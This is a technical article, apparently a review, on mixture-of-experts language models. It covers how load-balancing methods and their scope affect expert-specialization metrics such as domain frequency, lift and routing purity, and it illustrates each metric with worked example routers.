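# Measuring expert specialization in mixture-of-experts models trained under different load-balancing rules

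## Expert routing, load balancing and the table of counts behind the metrics

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. Most large language models of this kind are transformers, which take in text cut into word fragments called tokens and pass it through a stack of layers to predict the next token. In an ordinary transformer layer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, and a small learned network, the router, selects which ones process each token. The number of parameters can then grow without a matching growth in computation. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) built layers with up to thousands of experts in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. A later model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 128 experts per layer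 and uses eight for each token, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026).

Because different tokens go to different experts, the experts can come to do different work, which researchers call expert specialization. Many researchers want to know whether this division of work matches categories a person would recognize, such as program code, Hebrew or punctuation. They have proposed many metrics for specialization, but none is widely accepted, as Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) note in *MoE Routing Testbed*. Part of the difficulty is that developers nearly always train the model to use its experts about equally, and how they do this changes the counts used to calculate most of the metrics.

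### From router scores to output

In a layer with E experts, the router multiplies a token's vector, x, by a learned matrix to produce one raw score per expert. The layer selects the k experts with the highest scores (top-k routing), and each applies its own feed-forward network to x. The layer multiplies each expert's output by a weight, called the gate score, and adds the sum of the results to the token's representation.

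Suppose there are four experts with raw scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2. Experts 1 and 2 run, with weights that depend on the model's convention. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 across the four experts. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes a layer that uses the first two values unchanged. Falke and colleagues apply the softmax to the selected experts alone, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. Other models replace the softmax with another function. For given raw scores, both softmax conventions lead to the same selection, so the choice between them doesn't affect a metric that counts selections but can change one built on gate scores.

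Each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router and its own experts, so expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next. Some models also include shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's output, so measurements of routing exclude them.

### Why training needs balancing

Without load balancing, a router tends to send tokens to the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed this and explained it as a feedback loop in which these experts receive more training, improve, and so attract still more tokens. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) uses two experts and a single differential equation to model how softmax routing and positive feedback could shift the load abruptly to one expert. These two ingredients may be enough to cause the imbalance, but this is only a possible mechanism, because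 the model is far simpler than a real training run, where the experts change and the data is noisy.

Balancing has two aims, which Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, call effectiveness and efficiency. Effectiveness means that every expert gets enough tokens to learn something, since the parameters of an expert that receives none are wasted. Efficiency means keeping the processors busy. Developers of large models spread the experts over many processors (expert parallelism), and if one expert receives most of the tokens, the other processors have to wait for the one that holds it.

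Falke and colleagues point out that an expert stays alive if it gets a meaningful training signal over the whole run, whereas the hardware runs fastest when the load is even at every small step. They think the field adopted aggressive balancing because it conflated the two aims. An expert for Korean could sit idle through a German article and still learn plenty if Korean articles turn up often enough.

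### Balancing methods

A model's balancing regime consists of the balancing method, its strength, and its scope, which is the set of tokens over which the method encourages even use of the experts.

The most common method is the load-balancing loss, a penalty that developers add to the ordinary training objective:

L = E · Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the load of expert i (its share of all selections), and Pᵢ is the router's average score for expert i over the same tokens, with scores normalized across all E experts. L equals 1 if load and average score are both uniform across experts. It equals E if a top-1 layer sends every token to one expert and that expert's average score is 1. Selection is discrete, so no gradient flows through fᵢ, and the loss affects the router only through Pᵢ. Training shifts scores away from experts with high load, and selections change once the order of the scores changes.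 A coefficient λ multiplies L and sets the strength of the balancing.

L is a poor gauge of evenness, though. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's training software, gives an example with two experts, top-1 routing and six tokens. Two tokens go to expert 1, with scores of 1.0 for expert 1 and 0.0 for expert 2. The other four go to expert 2, with scores of 0.6 for expert 2 and 0.4 for expert 1. Expert 1 therefore has one third of the load and an average score of 0.6, while expert 2 has two thirds of the load and an average score of 0.4. L is 14/15, which is lower than its value under perfect balance. The report also describes a real run with 64 experts per layer. At λ = 0.05, the balancing loss fell by about 12% between an early and a late stretch of training, while the highest ratio,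 across layers and processors, of the busiest expert's tokens to the average rose from 2.7 to 6.3. In a branch from the same checkpoint with λ = 0.005, that ratio stayed near 2.6. This is one configuration, but it is enough to show that a low balancing loss is no substitute for counting the tokens.

Expert-bias balancing replaces the penalty with an offset bᵢ added to each expert's score before the top-k selection. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) update the offsets after every batch, lowering them for experts that received more tokens than average and raising them for the others, always by the same small step u. The offset affects which experts run but not the gate scores that weight their outputs. They adjust it using only past batches because, if a token's assignment depended on later tokens in the same text, the model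 could learn to use its routing to predict those tokens.

Two other methods balance the assignment of tokens to experts directly. Exact assignment uses an auction algorithm to give each of the E experts exactly T/E of the T tokens in a batch (in the top-1 case). Sinkhorn routing approximates this with less computation. It takes a table of scores with a row for each token and a column for each expert, rescales the rows and columns in turn until every expert's share is about equal, and selects experts from the result.

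Many developers also cap the number of tokens an expert may accept at once. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) gives 2 as a common capacity factor, which reserves room for twice an even load. At least half of that room stays empty, yet some experts still overflow. The layer either sends the surplus tokens to the next-best expert with space or drops them, in which case they pass on without any expert's contribution. If two experts on one processor have room for three tokens each, and the router sends five tokens to one and one to the other, separate caps drop two tokens. Olmo-core pools the six places, so it drops none.

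### Strength, and regimes that mix methods

Load-balancing methods have no common scale for strength. Wang and colleagues tried loss coefficients of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and zero. The small values let routing collapse, and the large ones damaged language modeling. In the bias method, the closest equivalent to a strength setting is the step u. They found that 0.0001 balanced too slowly early in training and 0.01 made the load fluctuate later, so they settled on 0.001. Falke and colleagues could not use u to control the degree of balance, because balance stayed the same within a certain range of u and the method quickly stopped working outside it. Exact assignment and Sinkhorn routing have no setting for strength.

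Recent models often combine load-balancing methods, so a label such as "loss-free" gives little information about how they were trained. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes expert-bias balancing together with a slight loss on each sequence. In the model's first few mixture-of-experts layers, a fixed hash of the token's identity determines the experts instead of a learned router. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) pairs a bias step of 10⁻³ with a sequence-level loss whose coefficient, 5 × 10⁻⁴, the model's developers consider relatively high. They also shrink the bias step toward zero after the warm-up phase.

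### Scope

In a large training run, each step uses one batch of perhaps hundreds or thousands of sequences. The software divides the batch among many processors, and each processor often works through its share in several portions, called microbatches, before the model's weights are updated. A load-balancing loss can take its counts from any of these levels, and the level it uses is its scope.

By default, many training frameworks count how many tokens each expert receives within one processor's microbatch, which may contain only one sequence or a handful. Qiu and colleagues argue that this amounts to balancing each sequence separately, so that even the tokens in a page of program code have to be spread over all experts, and that it suppresses specialization by domain. They instead add up the counts across processors. To test whether the benefit came simply from counting more tokens, they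 ran a control that balanced over a random sample of the whole batch, as small as a microbatch. The variety of the tokens mattered far more than their number. After 120 billion training tokens, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 8.167 with microbatch balancing, 8.038 with the whole batch and 8.041 with the small random sample.

Tao and colleagues distinguish five scopes for load balancing. The term "global load balancing" is ambiguous because people often use it for any of the last three.

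| Scope | Selections that enter the count |
|---|---|
| Instance | Those of one sequence |
| Rank-local microbatch | Those of the sequences on one processor in the current microbatch |
| Synchronized current microbatch | Those on all participating processors in the current microbatch |
| Buffered online global | Those on all participating processors, from the first microbatch of the training step up to the current one |
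| Exact optimizer-batch global | Those of the entire training step, with the final totals applied to every microbatch |

Olmo-core offers the first two for its loss. The last two differ because a buffer accumulates counts one microbatch at a time. The first microbatch uses only its own counts, the second uses the counts from both, and so on, and the software does not correct the early gradients once later counts arrive. The two agree only if a step has a single microbatch. An exact version would have to hold everything in memory until the step ends, or run the routing twice.

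So two models "with global balancing" may have trained under different rules. For example, the *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) calls its loss global-batch because it averages fᵢ across all parallel groups, which fits more than one row of the table. The approximation may reduce quality only slightly. Qiu and colleagues got a perplexity of 7.199 with a buffer and counts shared over 128 sequences, compared with 7.198 with counts shared over 512. But models with the same perplexity may still route tokens differently.

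Bias methods also have a scope, the set of tokens whose counts drive the update, and it can be ambiguous in the same way. A newer variant, quantile balancing, calculates each expert's offset directly from how narrowly tokens gained or missed a place with that expert. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that averaging offsets calculated separately on each processor generally gives a different result from calculating the offset over the whole batch, and that the average depends on how the batch was split.

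Balancing methods can appear to perform differently because they were applied over different numbers of sequences. Wang and colleagues reported that expert-bias balancing beat the load-balancing loss. When Qiu and colleagues applied both methods over four sequences, the loss had the lower perplexity, 8.167 against 8.521. Over 512 sequences the gap nearly closed, at 8.038 against 8.080. Falke and colleagues likewise conclude that the scope of balancing matters more than the method.

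A sequence can also span several domains, because developers commonly pack multiple documents into each sequence. Documents in Dolma3, a public training collection, average 1,650 tokens, so a sequence of 8,192 tokens holds about five of them. If the five come from different sources, balancing within the sequence leaves the router a little more freedom than it would if they all came from one source.

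### The table of counts

Many specialization metrics are calculated from a table of counts. An analyst runs a trained model on text whose tokens are labeled, for example by domain or language, and records which experts the router assigns to each token in a given layer. The table has a row for each expert and a column for each label, and each cell counts how often the router assigned that expert to tokens with that label.

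With top-k routing, each token selects k experts and adds one to k cells of its column. A column total is k times the number of tokens with that label, so the router's choices don't affect it. A row total is the number of selections an expert received, and dividing it by the grand total gives the expert's load. These loads add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/k, because a token cannot select the same expert twice.

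Not all papers follow this convention. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, divide by the number of tokens, so their fᵢ add up to k. Wang and colleagues scale theirs so that an even load equals 1. A count of selections also differs from a sum of gate scores because, as Shazeer and colleagues warned, one expert may receive a few examples with large weights and another many with small ones. If the layer has a capacity limit, the analyst also has to say whether the table counts all the router's selections or only those the layer carried out. Tao and colleagues caution that counts of the selections carried out can look even merely because the layer dropped the excess.

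Two summaries of the row totals are common in the literature. Falke and colleagues define expert utilization as the sum, over all experts, of the smaller of the expert's load and 1/E. It equals 1 when all loads are equal and falls as experts drop below an even share, though under top-k routing it cannot fall below k/E. Wang and colleagues introduced maximum overload, which they call MaxVio and calculate as the busiest expert's load minus the average load, divided by the average load. In their one-billion-parameter model, the busiest expert carried 72% more than the average load with the balancing loss (MaxVio 0.72) and 4% more with expert-bias balancing (MaxVio 0.04).

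Two sets of loads can have the same maximum overload but different utilization. With four experts, loads of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% give a maximum overload of 0.6, as do loads of 40%, 40%, 20% and 0%. Utilization is 0.85 in the first case and 0.70 in the second, where one expert receives no tokens. Both summaries also depend on which tokens the analyst counts, and these may differ from the tokens over which training balanced the load. Falke and colleagues always use the full batch.

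### Even load and concept alignment

Load metrics depend only on the row totals. Concept alignment, meaning whether an expert's tokens correspond to a category that a person can recognize, depends on how each row's counts are spread across the columns, which the totals don't show. Li points out that low load variation helps the hardware but does not necessarily indicate useful specialization. Teng and colleagues add that even traffic does not make an expert competent at the tokens it receives. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) includes a proof that load can be perfectly balanced even when the experts are strongly distinct. The proof establishes only that such an arrangement exists, and training may not find it.

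Three invented routers put numbers on the difference. Each has four experts and top-1 routing, and each receives text from four equally common domains, with every sequence drawn from a single domain. Router A sends 70% of each domain to that domain's own expert and 10% to each of the others. Router B sends 25% of every sequence to each expert. Router C sends all of domain 1 to expert 1; from each other domain it sends 88% to expert 1 and 12% to that domain's own expert. For 100 tokens per domain the tables are these:

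| Router | Expert | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Row total | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 25% |
| A | 2 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 25% |
| A | 3 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 100 | 25% |
| A | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 100 | 25% |
| B | 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 25% |
| B | 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 25% |
| B | 3 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 25% |
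| B | 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 25% |
| C | 1 | 100 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 364 | 91% |
| C | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 3% |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 3% |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 3% |

Routers A and B both have an expert utilization of 1, although only A separates the domains. Router C's utilization is 0.34. In training, the effect of load balancing on A and B depends on its scope. Both have perfectly even loads over a batch that mixes the four domains equally. Within a single sequence, B's load is still even, but A sends 70% of the tokens to one expert, so balancing each sequence separately would push A's routing toward B's. Router C has uneven loads at either scope and looks like the result of weak balancing or none. Yet its experts 2, 3 and 4 each receive tokens from only one domain, so a metric computed separately for each expert can easily mislabel them as specialized.

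## How often each domain uses each expert

To see whether an expert serves a particular domain, an analyst can divide each count in that domain's column of the table by the number of tokens in the domain, which gives the share of the domain's tokens routed to each expert. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) calls this share "domain specialization" in its analysis of OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. "Domain frequency" is a more neutral and more fitting name, because an expert can have a high share in one domain just because it receives many tokens from every domain.

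### Domain frequency and lift

For an expert e and a domain d, the domain frequency is

p(e | d) = N(e, d) / N(d)

where N(d) is the number of tokens in the domain and N(e, d) is the number of those tokens that have e among their k selected experts. The frequencies of one domain add up to k across the layer. If the router spread the domain evenly, every expert would have a frequency of k/E. This uniform baseline is 12.5% in OLMoE-1B-7B, where each token selects 8 of 64 experts. It is 25% in Mixtral-8x7B, a model from the company Mistral AI in which each token selects 2 of 8. A frequency of 25% is therefore twice the baseline in OLMoE and no preference at all in Mixtral.

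Lift compares the domain frequency with the expert's frequency over all the tokens in the analysis:

lift = p(e | d) / p(e)

A lift of 1 means no preference, and a lift of 2 means the domain's tokens use the expert twice as often as tokens in general do. Lift also equals p(d | e) / p(d), the domain's share of the expert's tokens divided by its share of all tokens. If all loads are equal, p(e) is k/E for every expert, so lift equals the domain frequency divided by the baseline. With uneven loads, lift can differ greatly from that ratio.

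Router A sends 70 of the 100 tokens in domain 1 to expert 1, so the domain frequency is 0.70 and the lift is 0.70/0.25 = 2.8. In Router B, every frequency is 0.25 and every lift is 1.

### The contrast between OLMoE and Mixtral

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) measured which experts the Mixtral model selected on different parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, and found no obvious patterns by topic. At every layer, the distribution over experts was very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts from PubMed and philosophy documents from PhilPapers.

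In OLMoE-1B-7B, Muennighoff and colleagues found many experts with frequencies well above or below the 12.5% baseline on specific domains. The router in the first layer sent nearly all arXiv tokens to the first expert, and the router in layer 7 often sent arXiv and GitHub text to the same experts. On C4, a general web crawl, the frequencies stayed much closer to the baseline. They ran the same analysis on Mixtral and found frequencies close to 25% for all layers and domains, in line with what its developers had reported.

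There are at least three proposed explanations for the contrast. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect the cause is upcycling, which means building a mixture-of-experts model from an existing model without experts. They believe Mixtral's developers built it from Mistral this way, so all its experts began as the same network and may have had limited room to diverge. Qiu and colleagues think microbatch balancing is part of the reason, for Mixtral and for most other models. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* attributes the contrast to Mixtral's small number of experts, since eight large experts may each have to hold much of the same knowledge.

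More than one of these explanations could be true, and comparing the two models cannot show which explanations hold, because the models differ in their number of experts, their training data and many other respects. OLMoE-1B-7B was also trained with a load-balancing loss, at a coefficient of 0.01, so such a loss does not by itself rule out high domain frequencies. Muennighoff and colleagues also infer that OLMoE's experts hold less redundant knowledge than Mixtral's. Frequencies alone are weak evidence for that, since two experts could receive text from different domains and still compute much the same thing.

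### Changing only the balancing scope

Testing the scope explanation requires models that differ as little as possible except in scope. Qiu and colleagues trained such models at three sizes, and at each size they compared a load-balancing loss calculated over a microbatch with the same loss calculated over many more sequences. The models have 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters, and each token uses 0.6, 2.54 and 6.6 billion of them, respectively. The smallest model has 64 experts per layer and the other two have 160. In all three, each token selects four experts and also passes through four shared ones. Qiu and colleagues trained the models on 120 or 400 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, and no layer dropped tokens.

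They then measured domain frequencies on held-out text. With microbatch balancing, most experts had the same frequency on English literature. A few had slightly higher frequencies on code and mathematics, but none exceeded 0.15. With global-batch balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Related domains also tended to share experts. Three Chinese test sets, including law and literature, had many high-frequency experts in common, and these hardly overlapped with the high-frequency experts for code. General English text had fewer high-frequency experts.

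The thresholds of 0.15 and 0.2 are easier to judge against the uniform baseline. If the frequencies are shares of tokens, the baseline is 6.25% with 64 experts and 2.5% with 160, so a value of 0.15 is 2.4 times the baseline with 64 experts and 6 times with 160. Some experts may therefore have had domain preferences even under microbatch balancing. The change between the two regimes is still clear, because the baseline is the same in both.

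Part of this change follows from arithmetic. A domain frequency is an average over the domain's sequences. If every sequence comes from one domain and balancing makes the load within each sequence perfectly even, then every expert's frequency is k/E in every sequence and therefore in every domain, whatever the experts have learned. A global scope constrains only the average over all domains. Tao and colleagues explain that it allows imbalance within one domain as long as other text in the batch compensates. Sequences that pack several sources together weaken the effect, but Qiu and colleagues describe microbatches as usually drawn from one domain.

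A low domain frequency in a model with narrow balancing partly reflects the balancing rule. It also does not rule out specialization within each sequence, where the router could still send, for example, all numerals to one expert and all punctuation to another.

Wider balancing improved prediction as well. The table gives the results for the load-balancing loss; MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

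| Model size | Training tokens | Sequences in scope | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 41.63 |
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 32 | 8.062 | 42.08 |
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 512 | 8.038 | 43.48 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 | 7.347 | 48.97 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 128 | 7.214 | 49.02 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 512 | 7.198 | 49.84 |
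| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 59.99 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 512 | 5.603 | 60.78 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 54.98 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 128, with buffer | 5.779 | 57.30 |

In the smallest model, perplexity kept falling as the scope grew from 2 sequences to 512, but most of the gain came early, and the improvement slowed after 128.

In these runs, widening the scope of the load-balancing loss lowered perplexity more than weakening the microbatch loss did, although both loosen the constraint. Cutting the microbatch loss coefficient from 0.008 to 0.004 lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.154, and a further cut to 0.001 raised it slightly, to 8.159. With the global loss, perplexity was 8.038 at the original coefficient.

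The control that used a small random sample of the batch had shown that the gain came from the variety of the tokens, and it gave the same pattern in the longer runs. Perplexity was 7.383 with microbatches of two sequences, 7.214 with the random sample and 7.198 with the full batch, so the random sample produced about nine tenths of the gain. Qiu and colleagues report perplexity and benchmark scores for this control, but not domain frequencies. The claim that varied tokens also produce the specialization is therefore an inference, though the arithmetic above makes it plausible.

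They also changed the scope partway through training, in runs of 100,000 steps with the smallest model. A scope of 2 sequences throughout gave a perplexity of 7.383, and a scope of 512 throughout gave 7.199. Widening the scope from 2 to 512 after 50,000, 30,000 or 10,000 steps gave 7.322, 7.297 and 7.283, so even the earliest switch closed just over half of the gap. Narrowing it from 512 to 2 after 50,000 steps gave 7.373, which removed nearly all of the advantage of the wider scope.

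They attribute the limited gains to routers settling early, and OLMoE's training history fits this. Muennighoff and colleagues compared the experts the router selected for each token at intermediate stages with those it selected at the end. After 1% of pretraining, up to about 60% of the selections already matched. Two models with the same balancing scope at the end of training may therefore route differently if one of them started with another scope, so a description of the balancing regime should include any such change.

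Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of specialization rests mainly on selection frequencies, without more rigorous validation. They also compared sums of gate scores, which belong with routing entropy. Their experiments give good evidence that the scope of load balancing changes which experts a domain's tokens go to, but selection frequencies cannot show whether the most frequently selected experts contribute anything particular to mathematics.

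### Evidence from DeepSeek-V3 and φ-balancing

While developing DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, DeepSeek's engineers made a similar comparison using two 16-billion-parameter models. One was trained with a load-balancing loss on each sequence and the other with expert-bias balancing over the whole batch. They measured relative expert load in three domains of the Pile, dividing each expert's actual load in a domain by its load under perfect balance. This is the domain frequency divided by the uniform baseline, so it is easier to compare between models with different numbers of experts. The model with expert-bias balancing showed stronger domain patterns.

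The two models differed in both balancing method and scope, so the load comparison does not show which difference produced the stronger patterns. DeepSeek's engineers separated the two when they measured validation loss. In models with one billion parameters, validation loss was 2.258 with the sequence-level balancing loss and 2.253 with either expert-bias balancing or a balancing loss over the whole batch. With three billion parameters, it was 2.085 with the sequence-level loss and 2.080 with each of the other two methods. Scope therefore seems to account for the better prediction. It may also account for the domain patterns, but the load comparison did not include a model trained with the batch-level loss.

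More recently, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, extended the scope beyond a single batch. Their method keeps a running average mᵢ of the router's mean score for each expert and uses it in place of the current load. In the version they recommend, the penalty is proportional to

Σᵢ Pᵢ (log mᵢ + 1)

An expert with high recent scores therefore carries a larger penalty, even if the current batch uses it little. However, the best setting tested gave the newest batch 60–70% of the weight in the average, so the influence of older batches fades quickly.

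The routed-token ratio measures specialization as the share of a domain's tokens that the router assigns to an expert. In a model with E experts, a value near 1/E is read as no preference and a value far above 1/E as strong specialization. A comparison of two layers in an eight-expert model covered six domains, including arXiv, books, C4 and GitHub. Domain preferences were sharper with φ-balancing than with the usual load-balancing loss.

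Chen and colleagues' ratio is the same as the domain frequency, but its baseline depends on how many experts are selected per token. Their formula has one selected expert per token, which fits a baseline of 1/8, or 12.5%, but their pretrained models normally select two. If both selections count, an expert with no preference has a ratio of 25% and could be mistaken for a mildly specialized one. They also mention that the sharper preferences came with mildly uneven loads, and uneven loads can raise domain frequencies by themselves.

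### Busy experts and rare experts

Router C from the previous section is an extreme case of this. Its first expert receives 91% of all tokens, so it has a high frequency in every domain.

| Router and expert | Domain frequency | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| A, expert 1 | 0.70 in domain 1, 0.10 in the others | 2.8 in domain 1, 0.4 in the others |
| B, any expert | 0.25 in every domain | 1 in every domain |
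| C, expert 1 | 1.00 in domain 1, 0.88 in the others | 1.10 in domain 1, 0.97 in the others |
| C, expert 2 | 0.12 in domain 2, 0 in the others | 4 in domain 2, 0 in the others |

Router C uses the same expert heavily in every domain, so that expert's frequency barely distinguishes one domain from another. Router C still looks more specialized than Router A when judged by the highest frequency in each domain, which is 0.88 to 1.00 for Router C and 0.70 for Router A. Dividing by the uniform baseline doesn't help, because it multiplies every frequency by the same factor. The relative load of Router C's busy expert is 4.0 in domain 1 and 3.52 in the rest, so the expert appears to specialize in every domain.

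The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* describes a similar case. The model has 96 experts per layer, and each token selects one. When expert-bias balancing was added to its load-balancing loss, one expert in the first layer received nearly 40 times an even share of tokens, while the least-used expert received none. Averaged over domains, the busy expert's frequency would have been around 40%, against a baseline of about 1%.

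Lift corrects for this by dividing an expert's frequency in each domain by its overall frequency. For any expert, the average lift across all domains, weighted by domain size, is 1. An expert can therefore have a lift above 1 in some domains only if its lift is below 1 in others.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to neurons, the individual units inside an expert's network. They ranked neurons by the size of their contribution on text from nine groups, which covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code in different task formats. In each layer, they selected the top 6.25% for each group, then kept only the neurons selected for a single group. For each expert, they divided a group's share of these neurons by its share across all experts in the layer. A ratio above 1 means that the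 group's neurons make up a larger share in that expert than in the layer as a whole.

They then used held-out documents to check whether the router sends more of a domain's text to the experts with high ratios. Separate documents are needed because the highest of many noisy frequencies will look impressive on the text used to pick it. The difference in routing was clear in most of the six models they tested. As a group, the selected experts received a larger share of selections from their own domain than from the others, by 26.0 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 13.5 in OLMoE and 3.7 in Qwen1.5-MoE. An expert used equally in every domain adds nothing to this difference. The models vary in many respects besides load balancing, so the differences between them are weak evidence about the effects of balancing rules. Not all domain labels reveal a preference. *RouterInterp* reports that lift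 stays near 1 across subsets of the Pile in a newer model.

Lift can make rarely used experts look important, which is the opposite of domain frequency's weakness. Experts 2, 3 and 4 in Router C each have a lift of 4 in one domain, higher than anything in Router A, although together they handle only 9% of the tokens. An expert that received a single token would also have a lift of 4 in that token's domain. Zhou and colleagues guard against this with a significance test, counting an expert as enriched only if its ratio would be unlikely to arise by chance.

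A significance test would not be enough for Router C, however. With enough text, its rare experts would easily pass because all their tokens come from one domain, but they process very few of the layer's tokens. One remedy is to average the experts' highest lifts, weighted by load. This gives 2.8 for Router A, 1 for Router B and 1.36 for Router C, which is consistent with how the tables look.

Lift also depends on each domain's share of the tokens analyzed. If half of all tokens came from domain 1 and the other three domains shared the rest equally, expert 1 in Router A would receive 40% of all tokens. Its frequency in domain 1 would still be 0.70, but its lift there would fall from 2.8 to 1.75. Lifts from two papers that used different text are therefore not comparable, even if the domains have the same names.

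### The ceiling that even load puts on domain frequency

Balancing can also hold domain frequencies down. The tokens of a domain that select an expert are only a part of all the tokens that select it, so p(d) · p(e | d) cannot exceed p(e). Dividing by p(d) gives

p(e | d) ≤ p(e) / p(d)

If the domain is common and the expert's load is fixed, this limit can be low.

Suppose a layer has four experts with top-1 routing and receives 400 tokens, 200 of them program code. Under even load, each expert processes 100 tokens, so no expert can take more than half of the code. The router can still separate code from other text perfectly by reserving two experts for code, each with a domain frequency of 0.50. Without balancing, the router could separate them just as well by sending all 200 code tokens, and no others, to one expert, which would then have a domain frequency of 1.00. The highest domain frequency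 is twice as large without balancing, although the separation is the same. Lift is 2 in both cases (0.50/0.25 and 1.00/0.50).

This limit does not apply to a rare domain. If code made up only 40 of the 400 tokens, one expert could process all 40 and still have room for 60 others. The expert's domain frequency for code would be 1.00 and its lift would be 4. Rare domains can therefore score higher than common ones in the same model, even if the router separates all domains equally well.

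OLMoE's training data shows how large this effect can be. Web pages supplied 3,860 billion of its 4,060 billion tokens, or about 95%, and arXiv supplied about 0.5%. If all experts had equal loads over this mix, each expert's frequency on web pages would have to be between about 8% and 13%, whatever the experts had learned. C4 is a different web crawl, so these bounds apply to it only roughly, but they largely explain why the experts' frequencies on C4 were so close to 12.5%. Muennighoff and colleagues reasonably took the even use of experts on C4 as a sign that load balancing works as intended, but it doesn't show how the experts divide the web pages among themselves.

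Even load allows an expert to receive anywhere from 0 to 100% of arXiv tokens, so one expert could receive nearly all of them. That expert would still process 12.5% of all training tokens, and only about 4% of the tokens it processed would come from arXiv.

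## Routing purity and the test against a reference router

Routing purity shows how much of an expert's traffic comes from one domain. It divides each token count by the expert's total, whereas domain frequency divides it by the domain's total. Falke and colleagues used purity as their measure of specialization in the MoE Routing Testbed, a small training setup whose domains are distinct enough that the researchers could write down in advance how a good router would divide the tokens.

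### Two ways to average purity

For a single expert, purity is the share of its tokens that come from its most common domain. Routing purity is the average over all E experts in the layer:

routing purity = (1/E) Σₑ max_d N(e, d) / N(e)

Here N(e) is the expert's row total. Each expert in Router A gets 70 of its 100 tokens from one domain, so the layer's purity is 0.70. Router B's purity is 0.25. In Router C, the busy expert has a purity of 100/364, or 0.27, but each of the three rare experts has a purity of 1, so the average is 0.82. Router C is closest to collapse but gets the highest score, because the rare experts have three quarters of the weight in the average while processing only 9% of the tokens.

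Purity comes from the study of clustering, where the usual formula is different. *Evaluation of clustering*, a section of a textbook on information retrieval, assigns each cluster to its most common class, counts the documents that this gets right and divides by the number of all documents. For experts, the same procedure gives

weighted purity = Σₑ max_d N(e, d) / Σₑ N(e)

which weights every expert by its load. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, apply this version to expert selections and note that lightly used experts then contribute little. Router C falls to (100 + 12 + 12 + 12)/400 = 0.34.

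| Router | Routing purity | Weighted purity | Expert utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Router C's two averages are equal by coincidence. Perfectly even loads always make the averages equal, so a gap between them always means that loads are uneven.

Utilization still adds information when purity is weighted. Suppose a top-1 layer has 32 experts and receives text from eight equally common domains, and the router sends each domain to its own expert. Weighted purity is 1, but 24 experts receive nothing, so utilization is 0.25. Purity is undefined for the idle experts because their row totals are zero, and the analyst has to decide how to treat them. Routing purity is 1 if they are left out and 0.25 if they are counted as zero.

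Li and colleagues also use a second measure, gradient-mass purity, in which idle experts count as zero. It replaces the count of tokens with the size of the gradients that each task produces in an expert's parameters. The two kinds of purity can differ widely because some tasks may produce larger gradients than others in every expert. In one set of runs, Li and colleagues trained small add-on experts for the language model RoBERTa on five classification tasks, without a balancing loss. Gradient-mass purity was 0.52, far above the 0.20 that five tasks with equal gradients would give. But the association between experts and tasks was 0.005, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The 0.52 therefore does not mean that half of an expert's tokens came from one task.

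### The lowest possible purity

Falke and colleagues give the range of routing purity as 1/E to 1, but the lower end should be 1/D, where D is the number of domains. An expert's D shares add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/D, however many experts the layer has. The testbed has 8 domains and 32 experts, so the minimum is 0.125 instead of 0.031. A model with a purity of 0.125 has not separated the domains at all, but under the stated range it would appear four times better than the worst case.

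The floor can be much higher when the domains are unequal in size. Li and colleagues show that weighted purity cannot fall below the largest domain's share of all tokens, because the largest count in each row is at least that domain's count. *SwaFlow* (2026), a report on a suite of open language models trained on Dolma3, states that web pages from Common Crawl make up 76.07% of the collection's tokens. A router that ignored the source of the text would therefore have a purity of about 0.76 on Dolma3, which is higher than Router A's 0.70 on four equal domains. Purity values from different mixes of text are comparable only if their floors are close.

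### How the testbed works

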